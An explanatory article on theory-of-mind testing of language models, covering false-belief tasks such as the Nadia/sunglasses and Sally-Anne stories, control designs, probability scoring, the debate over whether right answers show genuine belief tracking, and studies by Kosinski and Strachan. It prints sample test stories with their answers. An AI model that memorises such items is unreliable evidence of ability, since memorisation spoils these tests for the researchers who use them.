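# Theory-of-mind tests for language models: what right answers show about internal states

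## What a theory-of-mind test asks and how it is given to a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to others, and to use these to explain or predict what others do. For example, a man who sees his wife patting her coat pockets at the front door and calls out "kitchen table" has inferred that she wants her keys and doesn't know where they are. Psychologists have built dozens of tests of this ability, many of them for children. In recent years researchers have also given these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models now pass many of them, but researchers disagree about what passing shows.

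### From a chimpanzee to a false belief

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions about behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched four half-minute videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas. The trainer paused each tape near its end and gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. The trainer then left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to take cement blocks off a box before moving it.

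Premack and Woodruff interpreted Sarah's choices to mean that she thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. Every object appeared in every scene, so they could rule out that she had merely matched objects between the tape and the photograph. But they conceded that the experiment could not decide between their interpretation and two others. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, or she might have picked what she herself would have done in the cage. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the research that followed and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none at that date that they understand false beliefs.

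False beliefs had become the standard test because of comments on the original paper, including one by the philosopher Dennett (1978) in *Beliefs about Beliefs*. Bloom and German (2000) retell the argument in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket, and an onlooker expects a hungry character to search the basket. The onlooker may have attributed a belief to the character, or may simply know where the chocolate is and expect people to go where the food is. Both lead to the same prediction as long as the character's belief is true, so a convincing test needs a character whose belief is false.

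Dennett wanted a theory-of-mind test like a puppet show, ideally with no words in it. *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations* (Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett, 2016) describes his example, in which Punch throws a box to punish Judy, who he believes is inside, while the children in the audience, who saw her slip out, squeal with delight. According to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving on which Dennett was a guest, he thought that verbal questions would make the results impossible to interpret. Psychologists adopted the idea of testing for false belief, but they used verbal questions.

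### The two classic tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief task for children in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 so that autistic children could take it, and their version, with two characters called Sally and Anne, became the standard one. A false-belief task is a test in which the right answer follows what a character wrongly believes, and not how things are. This type goes by the name of unexpected transfer, and a new story of the type might run:

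> Nadia puts her sunglasses in the drawer and goes out to the garden. While she is outside, Tom takes the sunglasses out of the drawer and puts them in the rucksack. Nadia comes back in. Where will she look for her sunglasses?

In the first sentence, Nadia has a true belief about where the object is, and then she leaves. In the second, the object is moved without her knowing, so her belief becomes false. The right answer to the question is the drawer, where she still believes the object is. Most three-year-olds name the new place because they go by what they themselves know. Children begin to answer correctly from about the age of four.

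Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer added the second classic, unexpected contents, in 1987. Many psychologists know it as the Smarties task, after the sweets. In the form that Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, analysed, an experimenter shows a three-year-old a Smarties tube and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube, which turns out to hold something else, a pencil for instance, and asks what the child had thought was inside. Younger children typically do not own up to their earlier mistake. The question works equally well about somebody else, and that is the usual form for language models:

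> A tin on the shelf is full of buttons. There is no tea in it, but its label says "tea". Omar has never seen the tin before. He reads the label and does not open the lid. What does he think is in the tin?

Nadia is wrong because she missed an event, and Omar is wrong because a label misled him. A test that uses both kinds of story therefore covers two ways people come to hold false beliefs.

### What the controls rule out

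An answerer can give the right answer, "the drawer", because they missed that Tom moved the sunglasses. They would then pass without attributing a false belief to anyone. The reality question ("Where are the sunglasses now?") catches this. The memory question ("Where did Nadia put them at the start?") catches answerers who fail because they have forgotten the drawer, whatever they understand about minds.

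A true-belief control goes further by using a matched version of the story in which the character knows the facts, so that a different answer is right. Nadia stands in the doorway and watches Tom put the sunglasses in the rucksack, then goes out and comes back, so she will look in the rucksack. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used another version in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The second character moved a different object while the first was away, so the original place stayed correct. They wanted to exclude a recency effect, a habit of naming whichever place the story mentioned last. The two versions do not exclude the same shortcuts, as the answers that each shortcut gives show. In the last column, Tom moves an umbrella to the cupboard and leaves the sunglasses alone.

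| How the answerer chooses | Nadia is away | Nadia watches | Tom moves the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what Nadia believes | drawer, right | rucksack, right | drawer, right |
| By where the sunglasses are | rucksack, wrong | rucksack, right | drawer, right |
| First place in the story | drawer, right | drawer, wrong | drawer, right |
| Last place in the story | rucksack, wrong | rucksack, right | cupboard, wrong |

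A program that always names the first place passes both the false-belief story and the umbrella version. It fails only the story in which Nadia watches, so that story is the more useful control when a program may have learned the usual pattern of these stories.

In *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) explain that psychologists designed the true-belief control for three-year-olds, to check that those who failed the false-belief task were not just struggling with the storytelling. Three-year-olds pass the control, but at about the age when children start to pass the false-belief task, they start to fail the control, and many keep failing it until they are eight or older. One explanation is that four-year-olds do not reason about beliefs and instead use a cruder rule that a person who has been away at any point will get things wrong. The other is that the question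 is so trivial that older children suspect a trick. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür ran seven experiments to separate the two. When they removed the questions and had 75 children aged four to seven find a hidden sticker from an adult's pointing, every age group did better than chance on the true-belief trials. Warning children that some questions were meant for babies also helped under some conditions, but having the question asked by someone who did not know the answer did not. On balance, the results favour the second explanation. They are also a reason for care in interpreting a language model's wrong answer on a control, since the error may come from the oddness of the question.

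Even a well-controlled story requires abilities besides theory of mind. Bloom and German noted in 2000 that a child must follow two characters, see that Sally could not have observed the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she *should*. These extra requirements are called auxiliary demands. When experimenters reduce them with simpler questions or a memory aid, many three-year-olds pass. Bloom and German concluded that passing the task reveals much about a child's or an animal's concepts, but failing it may not. Their conclusion about passing may not hold for a program trained on human writing.

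### Other common tests

Strachan and colleagues gave models and people a battery that contains most of the other tests in regular use. In a faux pas story, a character says something hurtful without knowing the fact that makes it hurtful, such as calling a friend's curtains horrible when the friend has just bought them. The key question is whether the speaker knew. The hinting task ends with an indirect remark, and the answerer has to say what the speaker means and wants done. Irony items ask whether a speaker believes what they just said. The "strange stories" ask why a character says something that is not literally true, perhaps a lie or a bluff. Higher-order belief questions ask what one person thinks another person thinks, such as where Tom thinks that Nadia thinks the sunglasses are. Premack and Woodruff estimated that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

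### What a language model does with a text

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks, so "drawer" may be one token and "rucksack" two. To write an answer, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and computes again. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely token. At zero it always takes the most likely token, but at higher settings it can give different answers to the same story on different runs.

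Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that came next in the text. Most then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers don't need to write in a rule about beliefs at any stage.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the last word of the question about Nadia, one head might draw mainly on "drawer" and another on "Nadia". Another component then transforms each token's list separately. After the final layer, the list at the last token determines the probabilities for the next one. The numbers computed along the way are called the model's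 activations. The weights are the same for every story, so if the model stores a record of what Nadia believes as it processes her story, that record must be in the activations, which are computed anew for each text.

If a few questions with their answers come before the test story in a prompt, the model's answer often shifts towards their pattern, although its weights haven't changed. This is called in-context learning. Testers have to account for it even when they supply no examples, because in a chat the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones. Strachan and colleagues therefore started a new chat for every run of a test. The items within a run still followed one another in the same chat, and on the irony test the older model GPT-3.5 made more errors on early items than on late ones.

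### From puppet show to prompt, and two ways of scoring

The tester writes out the scene, adds the question and sends both to the model as a prompt. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, each item consisted of a fixed preamble, the story and its questions. Human participants read the same items on a survey page and typed their answers into a box. The published stories may have been in the models' training text, so the researchers also wrote new ones with the same logic but different details.

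One way to score the result uses the probabilities and needs no written answer. The tester ends the prompt at the point where the answer belongs, for example with "Nadia will look for her sunglasses in the", and reads off the probability of each candidate. The score is commonly a difference of logarithms:

score = log P(drawer | prompt) − log P(rucksack | prompt)

A positive score is a pass. If the model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.60 and "rucksack" 0.15, the first is four times as likely, and the score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.4. For an answer of several tokens, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens, which favors shorter answers unless the tester corrects for length. A change to the story may lower the score from 1.4 to 0.3 without changing the preferred answer, and a tester who looked only at the answer would miss this effect.

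It also has weaknesses. The score depends only on how the two candidates compare, so it is the same even if their probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01 and the model would nearly always have written something else. Some answers are also likely whatever the story says. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give the example of a fork that starts in the kitchen and ends up in the bedroom. A model could favour "kitchen" just because forks are usually there. Running the story again with the two places swapped removes most of that advantage. Companies that offer a model only through a chat window may not disclose its probabilities. With a reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, the probabilities straight after the question also leave out whatever those steps would have contributed.

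The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then have someone grade it by a set rule. This suits questions such as "Why did she say that?", which don't have two fixed candidate answers, and it is closer to how people take the test. Strachan and colleagues ran each test fifteen times per model, and five people marked the answers. Where two of them had marked the same answers, they initially agreed on more than 95 per cent. On the key faux pas question, only "no, the speaker didn't know" earned the point, so a reply that the story leaves the matter open counted as an error, just as "yes" did. On the irony items, models occasionally wrote "yes" and then gave an explanation that contradicted it, and the graders went by the explanation. Another team could reasonably have made the opposite choice in either case and reported different scores from the same answers.

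### What an acted scene loses and gains as text

A child at a puppet show sees everything on the stage and picks out what matters, whereas the writer of a story has already made that selection. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a writer to mention only what is worth mentioning, so they give every sentence some weight. Their example is a see-through bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A spectator would take for granted that Sam can neither smell nor taste what is in the bag, but if the text states this, a reader may wonder why and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label. Single words can have the same effect. In one published item, a hard drive of audio files "confusingly" carries a label for video files, which hints, before any character has appeared, that somebody is about to be confused. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them more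 prone to such readings. People also seldom write down what is too ordinary to mention, so a model may give a low probability to events that any spectator would expect.

Some other demands of the test are smaller for a model than for a child. The whole story stays in the prompt while the model computes its answer, so it can hardly forget the story as a child might, and the memory question mainly checks whether it retrieves the right sentence. Strachan and colleagues raise another difference. A child has seen the chocolate go into the box and has to hold back that knowledge to answer for Sally. A model has no viewpoint of its own in the room, only sentences about where things are and who was present, so it may have nothing comparable to hold back. If so, the same story is easier for the model in the respect that makes it hard for a three-year-old.

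Testing a language model leaves out the spontaneous reactions that Dennett wanted to observe. Moll and colleagues went back to his idea and filmed 32 children aged about two and a half, without asking them anything, as a puppet returned to a box whose contents had changed by accident. In the group that saw both a story in which the puppet knew about the change and one in which it did not, the children bit their lips, smirked or otherwise tensed up on 44 per cent of trials when the puppet did not know and on 6 per cent when it did. (In an earlier experiment, with a malicious culprit in place of an accident, the two figures were nearly equal, perhaps because the children felt sorry for the victim either way.) A language model takes the test only when it is prompted with a question, and it responds partly to the wording of that prompt.

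## Why the same right answer can come from different internal processes

If a model answers that Nadia will look in the drawer, a tester knows that the answer is right but not how the model got it. The model may have kept a record of what Nadia saw, or it may have followed a cruder rule that gives the same answer for this story. Researchers who studied children and chimpanzees faced this problem decades before anyone gave the tests to a language model, and philosophers have argued about it using imaginary machines.

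### Same answers or same computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from treating two questions as one. Someone who watches a person act infers a mental state, M, from the action by some computation, f. A model given the same action in words produces its own answer, M′, by its own computation, f′. A tester can ask whether M = M′, meaning that the model answers as people do, or whether f = f′, meaning that it also reaches its answers by the same kind of process. Hu and colleagues call the first standard behaviour-matching and the second computation-matching.

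Researchers who write that a model "has theory of mind" can mean three different things, each of which includes the one before. They may mean only that the model gives the answers people give. They may mean that it also computes those answers as people do, whatever that involves. Or they may mean that this computation is also like a theory, in that it contains an account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions and uses it to infer beliefs and desires from actions. For example, if Nadia walks to the drawer, the likeliest explanation is that she wants her sunglasses and thinks they are there.

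Even people may not understand others by applying a theory about minds. Some psychologists hold that we do it by simulation, putting ourselves in other people's place and noting what we would decide. Others think we perceive some mental states directly from visible features. Nobody has settled which process people use, so anyone who wants to show that a model uses the same one has to compare it with a disputed standard. It is also unclear how close the match would have to be, since a model's activity consists of long lists of numbers, while psychologists describe human thought in terms such as "belief" and "goal".

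Hu and colleagues explain the difference with multiplication. Suppose a program answers every problem by looking it up in a table of number pairs and their products. If a pair is missing, the program gets the problem wrong, then adds the correct product to the table. Its score rises the longer people test it, although it never learns to multiply. People memorize some products too, but they can also work out new ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when companies keep training commercial models on test questions the models previously failed.

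Their other example is the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and places it before a mirror. If it touches its own forehead and not the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but it need not recognise itself. The test is still useful for children, because there is no reason to think that they follow the engineer's rule. A pass is stronger evidence when the test-taker had fewer other ways to reach the answer. A three-year-old has had little chance to learn a rule about how stories like Nadia's end, but a language model has had that chance, because psychologists have been publishing such stories, with the answers, since 1983.

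On this analysis, people who say models have theory of mind and people who deny it can both be right. Hu and colleagues find that most claims in favour rest on matching answers, while most claims against come from tests meant to show that the computation differs. They want tests aimed at the computation, because nobody could list all the things people do with their theory of mind. How a model produces its answers matters even to a company that only wants its chatbot to spare people's feelings, because it determines whether the chatbot will answer well in situations that nobody has tested.

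### Four rules and three stories

The story in which Tom moves Nadia's sunglasses from the drawer to the rucksack can show which internal processes a set of tests rules out. Suppose four programs each use one rule to predict where she will look. The first always answers with the sunglasses' last location, and the second with their first location. The third, the absence program, answers with the first location if Nadia was out of the room during the move, and otherwise with the last. The fourth, the tracking program, keeps a record of what Nadia has seen or heard about the sunglasses and answers with the location in that record.

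All four get the false-belief story and its true-belief control. They also get a version in which Nadia is in the garden when Tom moves her sunglasses, and he calls out to her that he has put them in the rucksack.

| Rule | Nadia is away | Nadia watches | Nadia is away and Tom tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last place | rucksack, wrong | rucksack, right | rucksack, right |
| First place | drawer, right | drawer, wrong | drawer, wrong |
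| First place if she was absent during the move, otherwise last | drawer, right | rucksack, right | drawer, wrong |
| What she saw or heard | drawer, right | rucksack, right | rucksack, right |

The false-belief story and its control together rule out the last-place and first-place programs. The absence program passes both stories, although it contains nothing about what Nadia knows, and only the story with Tom's call from the house separates it from the tracking program. An average score can hide these differences. On equal numbers of the three stories, the last-place and absence programs would both score 67 per cent, but the first would fail the false-belief story and the second would fail the story with Tom's call. A tester therefore has to check which stories each program gets wrong to tell them apart.

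The programmer can also easily repair the absence program by adding "unless somebody told her, in which case name the last place", and it then passes all three. The tester then writes a story in which Tom lies and says that the sunglasses are in the cupboard. Nadia will look in the cupboard, but the repaired program answers "rucksack". The programmer adds a clause about lies, the tester writes a story with a note that Nadia never reads, and so on. Any finite set of stories fits some rule other than the one the tester has in mind, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from this problem and sets out a framework for deciding when a system's output justifies crediting it with a human ability. The framework treats successful output as only one part of the evidence.

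### A machine that answers from a list

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would answer any further test story correctly. The paper argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

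Block's programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because only so much can be typed in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence of that conversation. After each reply from the judge, the machine picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far and types the next sentence. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then deal with Nadia, Tom's lie and the unread note as well as Aunt Bertha could. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

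He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, but not that the process must be the human one. He imagined that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Denying them intelligence on that ground, he wrote, would be "crude human chauvinism". Some processes disqualify a system, but many others may be good enough. For theory of mind, proving that f and f′ differ would therefore not settle the matter, because we would still have to know what f′ is.

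Nobody could build Block's machine. He calculated that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the list has 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered this objection by saying that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. This works as a reply to a definition, but it doesn't help much in working out what an actual language model does. With a thousand names, a thousand objects and a hundred hiding places, Nadia's plot alone has about ten trillion versions, and no model has stored them one by one.

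A language model could, however, have stored the plot as a single pattern with blanks for two names, an object and two places. That pattern covers all ten trillion versions, and the absence program in the table is one such pattern. Block came close to this idea when he suggested that a hybrid machine might converse as well as most people do by combining a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. The realistic alternative to belief tracking in a language model is something like that hybrid. It will fail in some cases, and a tester has a chance of finding them.

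### Reading behaviour instead of minds

The same problem arises in animal research, even without a stored list. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued in *Chimpanzee minds* that a chimpanzee could pass every theory-of-mind test then in use by predicting behaviour well. Chimpanzees surely form general ideas of what others do. A chimpanzee that sees another purse his lips while his hair bristles can recognise a threat and expect a charge without thinking about what the other feels.

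Povinelli and Vonk applied this to experiments in which a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee competed for food. When only the low-ranking chimpanzee had watched an experimenter hide the food, it often went for the food. It held back more often when the dominant animal had watched too. The low-ranking chimpanzee seems to understand that seeing leads to knowing, but the rule "don't go after food if the dominant was there and facing it" predicts the same choices. As a control, the experimenters swapped the dominant animal for another that had not been present. Povinelli and Vonk answered that the rule can account for this too, if the low-ranking chimpanzee keeps track of which animal was there.

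Their argument is stronger than the objection that a simpler explanation exists. A chimpanzee has to work out what a rival has seen from cues such as the direction the rival was facing. Anyone who credits the chimpanzee with ideas about seeing must therefore also credit it with noticing this behaviour, which is already enough for it to make the right choice. More experiments of the same type would not help: "Control will chase control with no end in sight." In a story for a language model, phrases such as "goes out" and "watches from the doorway" replace the rival's posture, and a model might get from them to the answer without representing a belief.

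Suppose there are five cues from which a person can learn where an object is, and five kinds of behaviour that depend on where the person thinks it is, such as searching there or sending a friend there. Linking every cue directly to every behaviour takes twenty-five rules. A system that first records what the person thinks, and works from that record, needs only ten links, so a defender of mind-reading can argue that it is more economical. Povinelli and Vonk allowed that mental states could give the more economical account of some conceivable data, but held that they did not do so for the actual data on chimpanzees. A model with billions of weights has plenty of room for twenty-five rules, so economy alone is weak evidence of which design it uses. The two designs behave differently when a sixth cue is added. With a shared record, one new link is enough to get all five behaviours right, whereas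 without one a separate rule has to be learned for each behaviour.

### Tests that use the subject's own experience

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test that avoids this problem, adapted from one by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee first plays with a red bucket and a blue one. She can't see with the red bucket over her head, but she can see through the blue one. She then begs for food, for the first time, from people wearing the buckets. The colour is an arbitrary cue, and she has never watched anyone behave with either bucket on, so if she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she must be using what she knows from having worn it.

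In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined this idea with a false-belief test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They built on a 2011 experiment by Senju and colleagues with 36 eighteen-month-old infants. Half had played with an opaque blindfold and half with a trick blindfold that looked the same but was see-through. All then watched the same film, in which a woman put on such a blindfold while a puppet took a toy out of a box. Of the infants who had played with the opaque one, 14 of 18 looked first towards the side where the toy had been, as if they expected her to reach there. In the other group, 6 of 18 did.

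Kano and colleagues tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, using a fabric screen instead of the blindfold used with the infants. The screen was opaque for about half the apes. The others had one that looked identical from a distance but was see-through up close. The apes then watched a film in which a man saw an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes. While the man was behind the screen, the character moved the object to the other box and then carried it off. The man came back and reached out between the boxes for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. Those who knew the screen as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object. Those who had seen through it showed no reliable preference.

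Both groups saw the same film, so the rule that people search where they last saw a thing cannot alone explain the difference. But the evidence is fairly thin. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds, the groups did not differ in where they looked first, and the difference in looking times had a p-value of 0.033. Earlier tests gave mixed results. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person in a see-through visor, but they did use their experience of a screen when they could steal food from a competitor. Dogs failed a test of this type in 2024 (*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*).

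Even a clean result would leave another explanation open, as Kano and colleagues acknowledge. An ape may have learned only that this screen does or doesn't block a line of sight, and then applied a rule about how others behave when something blocks theirs. Andrews, a philosopher, likewise argues that the test Povinelli and Vonk proposed is open to their own criticism. She would test whether animals look for an explanation when somebody behaves oddly, rather than whether they predict behaviour. Still, any rule that explains success on the experience-based tests has to include a fact about the screen that the ape could only have learned by looking through it, and a rule about who has a clear view of what is already rather close to a rule about seeing.

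An equivalent test is hard to set up for a language model. A tester can write in the prompt that the blue bucket is see-through, but the model would get that information in words, like the rest of the story, whereas the ape got it from private experience. The model's training text also contains many descriptions of people with their eyes covered.

### Competence and performance

Failure can also have several explanations. In 2023, *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* reported no evidence that adults, who can certainly attribute beliefs, were influenced by another person's belief when they had to infer it from a blindfold. They may not track beliefs spontaneously, or the task may have been too demanding. They had to recognise the blindfold, remember what it was like to wear, apply this to the other person, work out what she could see, and then infer what she believed.

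Psychologists distinguish performance from competence because the same right answer can come from different internal processes. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance in experiments as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who knows the subject but panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily use the distinction to explain away a language model's successes but seldom use it to explain away its failures.

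A competent model can fail in several ways. The task may make auxiliary demands, which Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found to lower the scores of small models most. The model may also have too little computation to work with. One experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers, had to identify what was "too big" in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars. After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Finally, one process can interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, can contain a general method for the sums while memorised answers still cause errors, until further training removes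 those memorised answers.

In the told version of Nadia's story, a model that answers "drawer" could be following the absence rule or tracking what Nadia knows. The story does not say that she heard Tom, so a model tracking her knowledge might assume that she was too far away. A tester can add that she called back "Thanks!" and ask again. If the answer changes to "rucksack", the first answer was not evidence of the absence rule. If the model still answers "drawer", the absence rule becomes more likely, because the story now shows that Nadia heard Tom.

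Without some limit, an appeal to hidden competence could excuse any failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments that language models have no mental states, reasonably proposes that a failure counts against an ability unless an explanation compatible with the ability is at least as good as the explanation that the ability is missing. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without access to the individual letters. This is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The explanation is much better than a general remark that everyone makes mistakes, because it is specific and fits what engineers know about how models take in text.

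Millière and Rathkopf also warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be real competence. Their standard is whether the method is general and flexible. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person ever added that way, whereas a giant table of sums cannot, because it has no answer for sums it doesn't contain. The distinction between M = M′ and f = f′ doesn't capture this difference. Both the table and the inhuman procedure match people's answers without matching their computation, but only the procedure will work on new problems.

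### What can narrow the possibilities

Controls are most useful when the tester lists the rival rules first, then looks for a story where they predict different answers. Tom's call from the house, for example, separates the absence rule from its rivals. If the rules all predict the same answers, a high score doesn't help show which one the model uses, no matter how many stories are in the test.

Tests of generalisation change the surface details of a problem but keep its principle. In AGENT, a benchmark Hu and colleagues recommend, a program may learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then be tested on a scene where a barrier has a hole in it. The program passes if it learned that people avoid needless effort, but fails if it learned only about bridges. Researchers must use a model that is no longer being updated, preferably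 one with public weights, since otherwise the new scenes may end up in its training data.

Checking whether a model's choices fit its predictions also helps distinguish between internal processes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a rock-paper-scissors example in which a person who notices that an opponent only ever plays rock will both predict rock and play paper. If a model predicts rock but does not play paper, whatever produced the prediction evidently does not guide its choices.

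A long series of choices carries more information than a single answer. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that a person and a model may make identical choices by different processes, and they used games to look for the difference. In one game, the player is an employee who decides 150 times whether to work or shirk, while a computerised employer decides whether to inspect. The researchers expressed several strategies as equations and calculated which best predicted each group's choices. In one strategy, the player repeats choices that have worked before. In another, the player tracks what the employer tends to do, and in a third, the player also anticipates how the employer will react to the player's own choices. The third strategy best predicted the human players' choices.

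Some models also played a second version in which they had to predict the employer's move before each choice, and all of them earned more that way. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted worse than chance. Gemini's average payoff still rose from 14.2 to 22.4, a gain that better insight into the opponent cannot explain. It may have come from changing choices more often, since groups that switched more tended to earn more. The method is also limited to picking the best of the strategies that somebody thought to write down.

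Measuring a model's activations avoids some of these limits, and researchers can examine a program's internal activity far more thoroughly than a child's or an ape's. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) use such measurements to ask whether right answers come from machinery specific to reasoning about minds, from memorised stories or from general-purpose computation. But Hu and colleagues caution that the problem of definition remains. A researcher who finds a pattern of activity that tracks what Nadia has seen must still explain why it should count as a belief attributed to her rather than a record of who was in the room.

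## The case that passing the tests shows a real ability

When a five-year-old says that Nadia will look in the drawer and answers the control questions correctly, psychologists conclude, without examining the child's brain, that the child understands what Nadia believes. People who think that language models have theory of mind want models judged by the same standard. If a model gives the same answers to the same questions, then either it can also work out what Nadia believes, or the answers never showed that the child could. Few psychologists would accept the second conclusion, because it would discredit forty years of research on children.

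Defenders of this view can also explain how a program that only predicts text might have acquired the ability. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, points out that human writing is full of people who believe and want different things. To make sense of "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to distinguish what Virginie believes, what Floriane thinks and how Akasha actually feels. A model that does this will predict the next words better, and training rewards better predictions. Theory of mind could therefore emerge as a by-product of training.

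### Forty tasks with sixteen prompts each

Kosinski tested eleven models, from GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-4 (2023), on 40 false-belief tasks, half involving unexpected transfer and half unexpected contents. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories so that the models could not have memorised their endings.

In one of Kosinski's tasks, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The model had to continue two sentences: "The cat jumps out of the" and "John will look for the cat in the". In three control stories, John's belief was true because he watched the move, Mark phoned to tell him about it, or Mark only played with the cat and put it back in the basket. Kosinski then swapped the box and the basket in all four stories, which made eight stories with two prompts each, or 16 prompts per task and 640 in all. A model solved a task only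 if it got all 16 right.

Guessing almost never meets that standard. A model that chose between box and basket by tossing a coin would have a (1/2)<sup>16</sup> chance of solving a given task, or one in 65,536. A model that makes a consistent mistake also fails. For example, one that always names the place where the cat really is gets all eight prompts about the cat right but only six of the eight about John, so it doesn't solve the task even though it answers 14 of 16 prompts correctly.

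The smallest and oldest models solved none of the tasks. Two models of the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20 per cent and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies, though those studies mostly used a more lenient rule. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the controls is still instructive. When only the false-belief stories and their swapped versions counted, one of the GPT-3.5 models solved 60 per cent. Adding the controls cut this to 20 per cent, so on many tasks the model was either giving the false-belief answer whether or not that answer was right, or failing because of something else in the controls.

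Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time. Once John had put the cat in the basket, the model gave a probability of about 100 per cent that he would look for it there. When Mark moved the cat to the box, this probability did not change, but the model's prediction of the cat's actual location switched to the box. We would expect this if the model keeps track of both where the cat is and where John will look for it.

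Sixteen right answers still do not rule out every cruder process. The repaired absence program names the old place if the character was away during the move and nobody told them about it. If it also names the current place when asked about the cat, it passes all the transfer controls. A second rule, that people believe a label unless they have looked inside or someone has told them otherwise, passes the contents tasks. Kosinski thinks one ability underlies both types of task, because the models' scores on the two had a correlation of 0.98. But the eleven models differed enormously in size and age, and many scored zero on everything. Any two skills that improve as models grow would correlate strongly in such a group.

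### A failure that turned out to be caution

False belief is only one part of theory of mind, and a model might have learned that part alone. Strachan and colleagues therefore gave their whole battery of tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B. They also tested 250 people, about 50 per test, and another 1,657 people took part in follow-up experiments.

People and models all did almost perfectly on the false-belief stories. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and the strange stories, though only the difference on the strange stories was large enough to rule out chance. It scored clearly lower than people on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B showed nearly the reverse pattern. It was the weakest model overall, but it beat people on faux pas, getting everything right in all but one run.

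In the faux pas story about the curtains, GPT-4 could explain why the remark would hurt. But when asked whether the friend knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't include that information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might be unable to infer what the friend knew. It might generate the right answer among others but be unable to rank them. Or it might identify the most likely answer but avoid committing to it, perhaps because its developers had trained it not to assert things without proof.

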